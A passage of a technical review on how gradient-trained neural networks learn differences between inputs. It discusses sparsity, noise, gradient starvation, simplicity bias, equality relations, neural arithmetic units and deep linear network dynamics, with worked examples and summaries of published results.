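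Spindly networks can get much of the benefit of an L1 penalty without adding one to the loss. Zhao, Yang and He (2019), in *Implicit Regularization via Hadamard Product Over-Parametrization in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, prove that when each weight is a product of two factors, gradient descent under certain conditions finds a solution with few large weights, if it starts close enough to zero and stops at the right time. *Implicit Sparse Regularization* (2021) extends this to products of more than two factors. Using more factors allows larger starting weights and makes the stopping time less critical.

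### More examples and noisy answers

Without noise, a linear layer recovers the difference exactly once it has as many independent examples as inputs. Noise makes the disadvantage last longer. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, consider a target with variance 1, noise with variance σ² and m examples per input. Any rotation-invariant learner then has an expected error, beyond the noise itself, of at least

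((d − 1)/d)·σ²/(σ² + m).

They state this for a single input, but note that it holds for every linear target of the same size, including (x1 − x2)/√2. With 100 inputs, 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, the bound is 9% of the target's variance. Fitting weights to x1 and x2 alone would give an error of about 0.2%. With 100,000 examples the bound falls to 0.1%, so the gap between the two errors would rarely matter in practice.

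A shortage of examples therefore probably doesn't explain the gain Mou and colleagues found on sentence pairs. Even without the explicit difference, their final layer had about 900 training examples for each of its inputs.

When the answers are noisy, training a spindly network also has to be stopped early. All the methods that Warmuth and colleagues compare would eventually reach the same weights, which fit both the target and the noise. The spindly network passes close to the right weights on the way, while gradient descent learns the target and the noise at the same rate.

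Adam and a similar optimiser, Adagrad, give each weight its own step size. This generally breaks rotation invariance, but it doesn't make them better at picking out a few inputs. In the same analysis, they learned the noise before the target. Warmuth and colleagues point out in a 2021 talk that the simple form of Adagrad is still rotation invariant when all inputs are 1 or −1. Every weight then has the same squared gradient, so all weights get the same step size.

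Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, show that yes-or-no answers can cause the same problem without any added noise. If an example has a 70% chance of a yes, its label still records only a yes or a no. With n examples and s relevant inputs, the excess loss of a rotation-invariant learner is at least proportional to (d − 1)/n, while an early-stopped spindly network achieves about (s·log d)/n. Training on the probabilities instead removes the gap, because a linear model can then recover the weights exactly once it has more examples than inputs.

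### Tests on images and tables

These bounds assume inputs with a symmetrical distribution, which real data rarely have. Warmuth and colleagues therefore tested networks with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A network with a dense first layer and one with a spindly first layer both reached 85% accuracy. When the researchers doubled the number of inputs by adding random pixels, the spindly network stayed at 85%, but the dense one fell to 71%. The dense network's weights on the random pixels were almost as large as its weights on the picture's pixels.

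Tables often contain many irrelevant columns. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared several neural networks with methods based on decision trees, using at most 10,000 training rows per dataset. Adding random columns harmed the dense networks most. Randomly rotating the columns did not change the accuracy of a ResNet (a dense network with shortcuts between layers), but the accuracy of the tree-based methods fell below that of the neural networks.

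These experiments show that dense networks have trouble ignoring irrelevant columns, which is only part of the problem of learning a difference. A decision tree usually tests one column at a time, so it easily ignores the rest, but it can only approximate x1 − x2 with a series of steps.

Some newer networks for tabular data include a partial remedy. RealMLP, from *Better by Default* (Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart, 2024), multiplies each input by its own trained scaling factor before the first dense layer. The overall weight on an input is then the product of its scaling factor and a first-layer weight, much as in a spindly network. The factors are meant to help the network select inputs, but they start at 1 instead of near zero, so the preference for a few inputs is probably weaker than in a spindly network.

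Training on other tables may also teach a network to ignore irrelevant columns. *TabPFN* (2022), the first paper on the system, reported that adding uninformative columns reduced the system's accuracy, and suggested including more of them in the artificial training tables. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), TabPFN classified examples using two informative columns as the total number of columns rose from 4 to 512. Its ability to rank examples of one class above those of the other stayed high and stable. Like the earlier TabPFN results, this does not show that SGD on that table alone would have found the two columns.

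## What happens when another input predicts the answer as well?

If another input already predicts the answer, training may give a difference very little weight. Gradient descent changes the weights only while the network still has errors to correct, and the largest useful input corrects most of them first. A single input ten times as large as the difference ends up supplying nearly all of the output. Nonlinear features are less likely to displace the difference, because networks usually learn linear functions before nonlinear ones.

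### A rival ten times as large

Suppose each example has a label y, 1 or −1, and a single layer learns to predict it by logistic regression. One input, r, always equals the label. Two others, x1 and x2, share a large component unrelated to the label, but their difference d = x1 − x2 is always 0.1·y. Either r or d alone is therefore enough to classify every example correctly.

To start with, let the layer receive r and d as its two inputs. Its output is w·r + v·d, and it predicts 1 if the output is positive. Let m be the output times the label, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

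w ← w + η·s, and v ← v + 0.1·η·s, where s = 1/(1 + e^m).

Here s is the probability that the layer assigns to the wrong label. Both weights start at zero and every example changes them in the same ratio, so w is always ten times v. The input d is also about a tenth the size of r, so it contributes about 1% of the output.

The steps get smaller as the layer improves. With η = 1, s falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.001 after 1,000. By then v has reached only 0.68. Without r, v would have reached about 22 after 1,000 steps, because s would still be 0.1. More training increases both weights but never changes their ratio, which is the same as in the minimum-norm solution.

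The difference gets even less weight if the layer has to do the subtraction itself. Suppose the layer receives x1 and x2 instead of d, and each carries half of the difference, with opposite signs. Their weights then grow to 0.05·w and −0.05·w, and the difference supplies about 0.5% of the output. Giving the layer d as well as x1 and x2 triples this to 1.5%, but r still supplies most of the output.

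### When the rival fails

The table shows how well the layer trained for 1,000 steps on r and d performs if r changes at test time while d stays reliable.

| Value of r at test time | Accuracy | Probability given to the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the label | 100% | 99.9% |
| Always 0 | 100% | 52% |
| 1 or −1 at random | 50% | 99.9% or 0.1% |
| Opposite to the label | 0% | 0.1% |

When r is 0, the layer gives the right answer every time, but by such a small margin that a little noise in d would cause errors. When r is wrong, the layer gives the wrong answer with high confidence, even though d still has the right sign.

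Training examples on which r has the wrong sign can fix this. Suppose they make up one example in ten. The weight w then stops growing near log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, where the updates from examples on which r is right cancel those from examples on which it is wrong. Both kinds of example increase v, because d is right on all of them. The average s stays near 0.18 at first instead of falling to 0.001, and after about 1,000 steps the difference outweighs r and the layer classifies every training example correctly. If r is wrong on only one example in a hundred, this takes about 16,000 steps.

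### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a class with two distinguishing features. Every example in the class has the first feature, but only a fraction have the second. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify an example's class.

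Once the network recognises the first feature, examples that contain both features produce almost no gradient, so the network stops getting better at recognising the second. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, there is a proven limit on how well it learns the second feature. Suppose the second feature appears in 10% of the class's examples, and training stops when the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.99% on every example. The network then gives the correct class a probability of at most 72% when it sees the second feature alone. This result applies to a feature that is rare, whereas the difference above was at a disadvantage because it was small.

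They also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening the dogs and darkening the cats. It classified altered test photographs perfectly but got only 43.2% of the unaltered ones right. The training photographs also showed the animals' shapes, but brightness was enough to fit the labels.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gives a more general theory. It covers very wide networks, whose outputs are approximately linear in their weights, trained with an L2 penalty. If two features of unequal strength occur together in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. This holds at the minimum that training reaches, so training for longer would not remove the effect.

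Starvation, in which learning from one input reduces the gradient for another, differs from the slow learning of a difference between correlated inputs, where the gradient is small but lasts until the weights are right. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the term to Transformers, arguing that they learn syntax first because the loss curves more sharply in the directions that correspond to syntax. However, its proof treats the loss as a quadratic valley, where progress along one axis doesn't reduce the gradient along another. The proof therefore explains why meaning is slow to learn, but not why training would never learn it.

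Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, a remedy that penalises large outputs instead of large weights. They tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with colours added, where the network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test examples right, and spectral decoupling raised this to 68.4%. A network trained without colour reached 73.0%.

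This experiment is weaker evidence of starvation than it looks. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, and colour predicted them better during training. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty using the test set. Their experiment on celebrity photographs is closer to a case where training neglects a reliable feature. The task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. With a version of the same penalty, accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

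Spectral decoupling would not help in the worked example if r were always right. Penalising the output changes how far each step moves the weights, but every step still changes w ten times as much as v. The data have to include examples that distinguish the two features. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGD relies less on misleading features when batches are small and learning rates are fairly high, and proves this for linear models. Full-batch gradient descent doesn't have this benefit. The same limit applies here, because the choice of batch makes no difference if every example pushes the weights in the same direction.

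### Linear features usually come first

A difference is a linear function, which gives it an advantage when the alternative is nonlinear. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks by plain SGD and measured how much of their early performance a linear classifier could explain. One task was separating the first five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs from the last five. When the network's accuracy reached that of the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have explained 31%. The network later learned nonlinear functions but kept what it had learned in the linear phase, even when training continued until it fitted every example.

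Sometimes training never reaches the nonlinear phase. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on data with one linear feature, where a single straight boundary separated the two classes, and 49 banded features, where the classes alternated in five bands and separating them took several boundaries. Each feature predicted the label perfectly. To see which ones a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 banded features had no effect on the network's predictions. The result was the same with 249 banded features. When they removed the linear feature, the networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

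They call this preference simplicity bias, and measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed for the boundary. They also prove a version of it for a network with one hidden layer, one linear input and one input with three bands. The proof holds even if the linear input separates the classes by a much smaller margin than the banded one, so input size alone doesn't explain the preference.

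The experiment is relevant to differences in particular because Shah and colleagues randomly rotated the data first. This made the linear feature a weighted sum of all 50 inputs rather than a single input, typically with about as many negative weights as positive ones. The networks learned this combination easily and relied on it instead of the other features.

The networks relied on the linear feature even when it was less accurate than the others. In another test, it could predict only 95% of labels, while each of the other features, now with seven bands, could predict all of them. The networks reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test examples and at least 98% on training examples, without using the bands. They had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong. In the worked example, such errors were enough to make the layer learn the difference, but a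 network with thousands of weights can fit those examples individually without learning the feature that explains them.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. A complex feature takes longer to describe than a simple one, but if it predicts better, it slightly shortens the description of every example. With enough examples, the total saving exceeds the extra length needed to describe the feature. The theory predicts that networks then switch from the simple feature to the complex one, and on a partly artificial benchmark they switched as predicted.

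Newer work also qualifies the claim that networks ignore complex features. Shah and colleagues had joined pictures of digits to photographs of cars and trucks, and found that only the digits affected the predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task, treats the networks' top-ranked components as their most important features, and finds that the networks do respond to the photographs. A feature can be present inside a network and have almost no effect on its output, as was true of the difference in the worked example.

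### Differences inside a nonlinear function

Being linear doesn't help a difference that is only useful as a step towards a nonlinear answer. XOR is a good example. With inputs of 1 and −1, and a label of 1 when they differ and −1 when they match, the label equals

½|x1 − x2| − ½|x1 + x2|.

A ReLU network can compute the label with four hidden units, two of which use the plain difference. But x1 − x2 has no correlation with the label, because it is 2 and −2 equally often when the label is 1, and 0 when the label is −1. The gradient therefore moves the units very little towards the difference at the start of training.

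*SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that SGD can nevertheless learn XOR from two of d inputs, using a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) add a third input that nearly always equals the label. They prove that SGD learns this input first and exponentially fast. If the third input differs from the label on a small enough share of training examples (well below 1/log d), the network still relies on that input at the point when it would otherwise have learned XOR. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the third input equals the label and 0% on the rest.

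The proof explains why the network learns the third input first and why XOR is then starved of gradient. Early in training, the weights for the third input and for XOR both grow by a constant factor per step, but the third input also gets a direct push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d. Later, the network fits most examples so well that the gradient for XOR becomes exponentially small.

In their simulations with 100 inputs, XOR remained suppressed when the third input predicted the wrong answer on 10% of examples. When it was wrong more often, several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept using the third input. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already found this division of units into separate groups, and reported that networks keep the misleading feature even after fully learning the right one.

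LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model with one hidden unit, in which XOR eventually overtakes the third input at any fixed failure rate. XOR's growth rate is 0.40 when the third input fails on 10% of examples and 0.09 when it fails on 1%. As in the worked example, the delay occurs because few failures leave little gradient.

### When does size matter?

If one input is always right, any layer that gives it enough weight fits the data, and that input's size determines how much weight the difference gets. When both features are sometimes wrong, the data can determine the best weights. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues tested this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), using two noisy features spread over 100 inputs. They made the less accurate feature up to 64 times as large as the other, then compared each trained model with the best possible classifier. Linear models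 were relatively unbiased, but networks with a hidden layer of ReLU units relied too much on the larger feature, even when it was right 85% of the time and the other was right 90% of the time.

A single linear layer learns a small difference slowly but can still give it the right weight eventually, as long as the larger input predicts the wrong answer often enough to show that the difference matters. Adding a nonlinear hidden layer can make the bias towards the larger input permanent.

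Even the weights that best fit the training data may favour the rival. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) derives the final weights of a linear network trained on clustered data. Suppose the rival predicts the answer in two clusters that each hold 47.5% of the examples, but not in two that each hold 2.5%. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and one unit from the origin, and the variance within clusters is 1, the formula gives the directions of the large clusters about 13 times as much weight as those of the small ones. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are almost equal. These weights minimise the squared error, so neither longer training nor a better optimiser would change them.

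Differences between neighbouring pixels are often harder to learn from photographs, because those pixels usually have similar brightness. Gradual changes across an image, called low-frequency components, account for most of its variance, while high-frequency components capture the differences between nearby pixels. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies images in which texture matters and the high-frequency components predict the answer better than the low-frequency ones. Networks often still learned from a few low-frequency components.

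## Does a network that fits its training pairs compute the difference on new ones?

A network that fits its training pairs often fails to compute the difference on new ones, because many other functions also fit those pairs and the network can learn any of them. How badly it fails depends on how the new pairs differ from the training pairs. If an input was always 0 in training, the network has learned nothing about that input. If the new numbers are only larger, a linear layer usually still works, while a network with ReLU units may not. Studies disagree about whether networks can learn to test equality, which requires a difference and one nonlinear step. One group found that ordinary networks did little better than guessing on new pairs, and another found that they were nearly perfect.

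### Inputs that are always 0

The gradient for a first-layer weight is its input multiplied by an error signal from the rest of the network. If that input is 0 in every training example, the gradient is 0 at every step, and the weight keeps its random starting value.

Suppose a linear layer has to subtract one four-bit binary number from another. It has eight inputs, one per bit, and the right weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the first number and −8, −4, −2 and −1 for the second. If all the training numbers are even, both last bits are always 0. Training finds the other six weights, but the weights on those two bits keep their initial values, say 0.1 and −0.2.

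The layer is now correct for every pair of even numbers. For 7 − 4 it computes 4 + 2 + 0.1 − 4 = 2.1 instead of 3. For 7 − 5 it gives 1.9, which is nearly right only because the last bits of 7 and 5 cancel in the true difference. Training on more even numbers would not change these results.

In 2001, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks do not learn general rules. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks Need Inductive Bias to Learn Equality Relations* (Weyde and Kopparti, 2018) describes his example, a network that had learned equality on even binary numbers but could not transfer it to odd ones. The last bit was never 1 in training, so nothing in training taught the network to treat 6 and 7 as different.

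An L2 penalty would shrink the untrained weights to zero and remove the random error, but the layer would still ignore the last bit. Coding the bits as −1 and 1 doesn't solve the problem either. The last bit is then −1 in every training example, so its weight does change, but the weight's gradient is always the negative of the gradient for the unit's constant. The training data therefore can't be used to separate the bit's effect from the constant's.

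Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, point out that the problem is worst when every object has its own input, which is 1 for that object and 0 for all others. If objects A and B never appeared in training, the weights on their inputs are still random, so the network cannot distinguish the pair (A, A) from the pair (A, B), and its accuracy on such pairs is 50% on average. A single input that records a property such as height doesn't have this problem, because every object in the training set helps to train that input's weight.

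### Equality is a difference and a nonlinear step

Two vectors x and y are equal if every entry of x − y is zero. A network can test this by adding up the absolute differences between entries and outputting "equal" if the total is below a threshold. Each absolute difference takes two ReLU units, ReLU(xᵢ − yᵢ) and ReLU(yᵢ − xᵢ).

This construction uses two hidden units per entry, but it is possible to use fewer. For three-bit vectors, the weights (4, 2, 1) on x and (−4, −2, −1) on y give the difference between two binary numbers. This difference is zero only if the vectors are equal, so two ReLU units are enough to test equality by computing its absolute value. For long vectors, these weights would become very large. Ten hidden units can instead compute the absolute values of five weighted differences with random weights, and a random unequal pair would almost never give five values near zero.

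A small network can therefore represent equality, but training may not find that solution. In the smallest case, x and y are single bits, and the target is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not. If the training set contains (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), both 1 − |x − y| and the linear function 1 − x − y fit it exactly. For the remaining pair, (1, 1), the first correctly gives 1, but the linear function gives −1, which is even further from 1 than the 0 it gives for unequal pairs. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks usually learn linear functions before nonlinear ones. If a network learns the linear function first here, training has no error left to correct.

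### Networks that did not learn equality

Weyde and Kopparti trained networks to say whether two binary vectors were equal, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The plain network had one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units. They trained it with Adam for 20 passes through the data and averaged results over 10 runs. They then added differential rectifier (DR) units, which compute |x − y| for each entry with fixed weights. One design used the DR units as extra inputs, and the other placed them beside the hidden layer and fed them straight into the output.

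| Length of vectors | Plain network | DR units as inputs | DR units beside the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 82% | 100% |
| 3 | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 37% | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 52% | 75% | 100% |
| 30 | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| 100 | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The DR units beside the hidden layer compute the absolute differences, so the output layer only has to give each difference a weight in favour of "unequal", which is a linear problem. For vectors of length 10, this network was perfect even when trained on only 10% of the data.

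The data sets were tiny for the short vectors. There are only four equal pairs of two-bit vectors. Weyde and Kopparti added four unequal pairs and trained on three quarters of the total, so they had six training pairs and two test pairs. For three-bit vectors they had 12 and four. From length 10 upwards they had about 1,500 training pairs, so the plain network's 52% at length 10 is stronger evidence than its 52% at length 2.

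They also did little tuning. They tried two or three hidden layers and up to 30 hidden units, saw no significant change, and did not search the other settings systematically.

Another of their tasks shows that the DR units help little when they don't suit the problem. The network had to detect whether one three-bit vector was the reverse of the other. The plain network scored 50%, the one with DR units as inputs 55%, and the one with DR units beside the hidden layer 58%. The units compare bits in the same position, but this task requires comparing the first bit of each vector with the last bit of the other.

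Reversing the order leaves the middle bit in place, so the DR unit that compares the middle bits was still useful. Answering "reversed" whenever those bits matched would score about 79% if the other pairs were random. The network had that unit but reached only 58%. DR units specify which entries to compare, and when those are the wrong entries for the task, training does not easily make up for it.

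### What helped a little

Kopparti and Weyde (2019) used larger data sets for the longer vectors in a follow-up, *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*. The plain network now scored between 48% and 55% at every length, so the earlier spread from 37% to 75% was probably noise. The same networks averaged 100% on their training pairs.

Most of their other tests used three-bit vectors:

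| Change to the plain network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Five hidden layers instead of one | 55% | 61% |
| Sigmoid or tanh units instead of ReLU | 55% | 58% |
| Bits coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 | 55% | 58% |
| 100 hidden units instead of 10 | 50% | 50% |

Kopparti and Weyde report that the first three gains are statistically significant. But if each run had four test pairs, as their description implies, 10 runs give 40 predictions, and going from 55% to 61% means getting two or three more of them right. The gains also did not accumulate, as a network with five layers, sigmoid units and the −1/1 coding scored 58%.

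Training on more data had a larger effect. With 10-bit vectors, accuracy rose gradually as the share of pairs used for training went from 75% to 95%, but never passed 68%.

### Networks that did learn equality

Geiger and colleagues gave an ordinary network the same kind of problem, and it succeeded. Each object was a vector of 10 random real numbers. The network received two of these vectors and had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, with no built-in way to compare them. Half of the training pairs were equal, and no pair appeared twice. The test pairs used only vectors absent from training.

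Accuracy rose above 50% almost at once and came close to 100% after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. Learning was faster still with vectors that had first been adjusted so that a simple classifier could read up to 10 yes-or-no properties from them. These results are averages over 20 runs at the best settings tried, so they show that a network can learn equality through training, but not how often it would with untuned settings.

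They also tested a harder task, in which the network receives two pairs and has to detect whether the pairs match, meaning that both are equal or both are unequal. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples. They also took a network that had already learned simple equality and applied it to each pair, then to the two results. This network was better than chance before any further training and nearly perfect within 2,000 examples.

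No such network can be exactly right on all real vectors. Its output is continuous, so if it classifies (x, x) as equal with any margin, it also classifies some pairs of very slightly different vectors as equal. This hardly matters for random vectors of 10 numbers, which are rarely close together. In effect, the network learned to test whether the difference is small, which works as well on this data as testing whether it is zero.

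### Why the two results differ

Geiger and colleagues blame the earlier failures on the choice of inputs. Marcus used inputs that each stand for a separate feature, as did Weyde and Kopparti, and this can leave weights untrained. Untrained weights fully explain Marcus's example, but not the failures on random 10-bit vectors, where every weight gets trained because each bit is 1 in about half of the training pairs.

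Weyde and Kopparti also checked whether the network failed because the test vectors were unfamiliar. They put all the test vectors into the training set, as members of unequal pairs, and the plain network still scored 50%. It scored 52% when each vector appeared in both positions. This check has a weakness, because a network could learn from this training that those vectors belong to unequal pairs.

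The number of examples isn't enough to explain the results either. At length 10, Weyde and Kopparti had about as many training pairs as Geiger and colleagues needed, and went through them 20 times. Several other differences could matter, but nobody varied them separately: 10 hidden units versus 100, a fixed set of pairs versus a stream of new ones, binary versus real numbers, and default settings versus a search for the best. Kopparti and Weyde did try 100 hidden units, but only on three-bit vectors, with just 12 pairs to learn from.

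The 2019 figures for longer vectors are also hard to reconcile. At length 20, the plain network had 432 weights and constants and at least 7,500 training pairs. A network that small normally can't memorise so many arbitrary answers, so if it got them all right, it would have found some rule that should also work on new pairs from the same source. Yet its test accuracy was 49%. The 100% training accuracy may not have held at every length. Training the network of Geiger and colleagues on Weyde and Kopparti's binary vectors, and reporting both accuracies, would settle much of this.

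### Larger numbers than in training

New pairs can also differ from the old ones in size. Suppose the training numbers lie between 0 and 10, and a network with one hidden unit computes

ReLU(x1 − x2 + 10) − 10.

The difference is never below −10 on this range, so the ReLU never cuts anything off and the output is always x1 − x2. For (30, 0) the output is still right, but for (0, 30) it is −10 instead of −30. A unit such as tanh does worse because its output is bounded in both directions.

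*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (Trask, Hill and colleagues, 2018) tested this with networks that took 100 inputs. Each network had to pick out two stretches of the inputs, add up each to get a and b, and output a + b or a − b. Inside the training range, every kind of network did well on both tasks. Outside it, a network with ReLU units still added almost perfectly, but its mean squared error on subtraction was 14.5% of an untrained network's. In a simpler test, networks with three nonlinear hidden layers could not reliably copy a single number from outside the training range.

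One variant of ReLU, called CReLU, did extrapolate on subtraction. It passes on both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) for each weighted sum z, and their difference is exactly z. The next layer can therefore recover a linear function that holds for inputs of any size.

For the same purpose, Trask and colleagues designed the neural accumulator (NAC), a linear layer whose weights are biased toward −1, 0 and 1. Each weight is tanh(p)·sigmoid(q), where p and q are trained numbers, so it lies between −1 and 1 and changes very slowly near −1, 0 or 1. Their neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) adds a second part that multiplies and divides, and a trained gate that selects between the two parts.

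### How reliably do these units train?

Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, repeated the task from 100 random starts for each network. They trained with Adam on inputs between 1 and 2, for up to five million steps, and tested on inputs between 2 and 6. They also introduced the neural addition unit (NAU), which keeps each weight between −1 and 1. Later in training, it also penalizes each weight's distance from the nearest of −1, 0 and 1.

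The table lists their success rates alongside the errors that Trask and colleagues found outside the training range. The errors are scaled so that an untrained network has an error of 100.

| Network | Error, a + b | Error, a − b | Runs that succeeded, a + b | Runs that succeeded, a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 7% |
| ReLU | 0.0 | 14.5 | 62% | 0% |
| NAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
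| NALU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14% | 14% |
| NAU | not tested | not tested | 100% | 100% |

The 7% for linear networks is probably mostly a result of the standard for success, rather than direct evidence that training can add but can't subtract. Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, proposed comparing each trained network with a nearly perfect one, whose weights are all wrong by 0.00001. In their 2020 example, weights that should be 1 are slightly too small and weights that should be 0 are slightly too large.

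With 100 inputs averaging 4, such weights make a and b each too large by about 0.002. Adding a and b gives an error of 0.004, so any network with a smaller typical error passes. When b is subtracted from a, the two errors nearly cancel, leaving about 0.0001. A linear network whose answers were typically off by 0.001 would pass on addition and fail on subtraction.

Both standards allow an error of about one part in 50,000 of the answer. But a + b is around 200 on the test inputs and a − b is typically around 6, and the small errors left in the weights are no smaller when the answer is smaller. Trask and colleagues' measure, which rounds an error of this kind to 0.0, gives a better idea of whether a linear network has learned to subtract.

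The NAC and NAU passed the stricter test in every run, so pulling weights towards −1, 0 and 1 makes them more exact. The ReLU network's failure is also real, since it appears on both measures.

The NALU can compute everything the NAC can, but its added ability to multiply made subtraction harder to learn, and only 14% of runs solved it. Madsen and Johansen attributed the failures to the gate. Both parts of the unit start to fit the data, then the gate settles on one of them more or less at random. If it settles on multiplication, the part that could subtract gets no gradient. When only the second layer was a NALU, 34% of runs solved addition, and 51% did so when the two parts of the unit had separate weights.

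Even the successful units varied in how fast they learned. Half of the NAU's runs solved subtraction within 5,000 steps, but the average was 160,000 because some runs took far longer.

Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, compared the published results and rated the NAU best for addition and subtraction. They warn that the papers are hard to compare, because one used five million training steps and 100 starts while others used 50,000 or 100,000 steps and 10 starts. They describe an improved NALU that restarts from new random weights whenever training stalls. Restarting is practical for a unit on its own, but may take too much computation when the unit is part of a large network. *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025) presents a newer unit that limits values in a similar way to the improved NALU.

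Adding an exact unit such as the NAC to a larger network doesn't make the whole network exact. Trask and colleagues trained a program to reach a square on a grid at a given time, which in training was between 5 and 12 steps from the start. An ordinary network got worse when the time was later than 13. A network with a NAC did well up to 19, but never reached the square for times beyond 20. They suspect that the rest of the network was still processing part of the number outside the NAC.

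These units are also designed for plain sums and differences. The NAU's penalty is largest when a weight is 0.5 or −0.5. For the running example's target, x1 − 0.5·x2, a single NAU would therefore get the first weight right, but the penalty would push the second away from −0.5.

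## Do more layers make a difference harder to learn?

Extra layers can delay learning a difference, mainly when the starting weights are small. Larger starting weights or connections that skip layers remove most of the delay. Networks with nonlinear layers can also get stuck, but in the best-understood case they settle on a linear function, which is harmless if the target is a plain difference, since that is itself linear.

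Gradient descent fails in principle on some functions that a network can represent. The standard example is parity, where the gradient contains almost no information about the right answer. For a difference, however, the first gradient contains enough information to work out the right weights exactly.

### Two linear layers start slowly and finish quickly

Suppose the target depends only on the plain difference, so that only the weight in the difference direction matters. Call this weight a. With one linear layer and small steps, it grows at the rate

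da/dt = s − λa.

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate, λ is the variance of the inputs along the difference direction, and s is their covariance with the target along that direction. The weight a stops growing at s/λ. In the running example λ is 0.01, and setting s to 0.01 makes the correct weight 1.

A second linear layer replaces a with a product uv. The gradient for each factor is the old gradient times the other factor, so du/dt = v(s − λuv) and dv/dt = u(s − λuv). By the product rule, a then grows at the rate (u² + v²)(s − λa). If u and v start equal they stay equal, which gives

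da/dt = 2a(s − λa).

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) develops the general theory for linear networks of any depth.

At a given value of a, two layers learn 2a times as fast as one, so they are slower until a reaches 0.5 and faster after that. Starting from a = 0.001, the two-layer network at first learns at 1/500 the speed of a single layer. It reaches half the target at t = ln(999)/0.02, or about 345, compared with 69 for a single layer. With a learning rate of 0.5, that is 690 steps instead of 138.

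For L layers with equal weights, the factor 2a becomes L·a^(2 − 2/L). The table shows the times for a product of weights that starts at 0.001.

| Linear layers | Time to half the target | Time from half to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 391 |
| 2 | 345 | 230 |
| 3 | 914 | 163 |
| 4 | 1,553 | 126 |

The four-layer network makes almost no progress for a long time, then improves suddenly. If training stopped at t = 1,000, the network would seem unable to learn the difference, even though it would have learned it before t = 2,000.

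Learning speed depends heavily on the starting weights. If the product starts at 0.1 instead of 0.001, two layers reach half the target at about 110 instead of 345. If both factors start at exactly zero, they never change, because each one's gradient is multiplied by the other.

The sign of the right weight also matters when u equals v, because their product cannot be negative. If the right weight is −1, training shrinks both factors towards zero, and they stay there. Random starting weights are almost never exactly equal, and an imbalance lets the product change sign. For example, suppose the right weight is 1 and the factors start at 0.1 and −0.01. The second factor soon becomes positive, and the product reaches half the target after about 310 steps.

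### The common direction can help the difference

The target of the running example, x1 − 0.5·x2, also depends on the sum of the inputs, which shortens the delay. In a network with one hidden unit, whose output is v·(u1·x1 + u2·x2), both directions share the output weight v. The network learns the common direction within the first few units of time, which raises v to about 0.6.

By then v has already grown, so the part of the weights that represents the difference starts growing at about 0.35 (v²) times the speed of a single layer, and it speeds up as v increases. It reaches half its final size at about 130, less than twice as long as a single layer takes. So an extra layer slows learning much less here than when the difference is the whole target.

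### Very deep linear networks

More layers also make the loss curve more sharply near the solution, so the largest stable learning rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Saxe and colleagues accounted for this and found that the number of training steps needed stays finite as depth goes to infinity. The extra delay is inversely proportional to the starting product of the weights.

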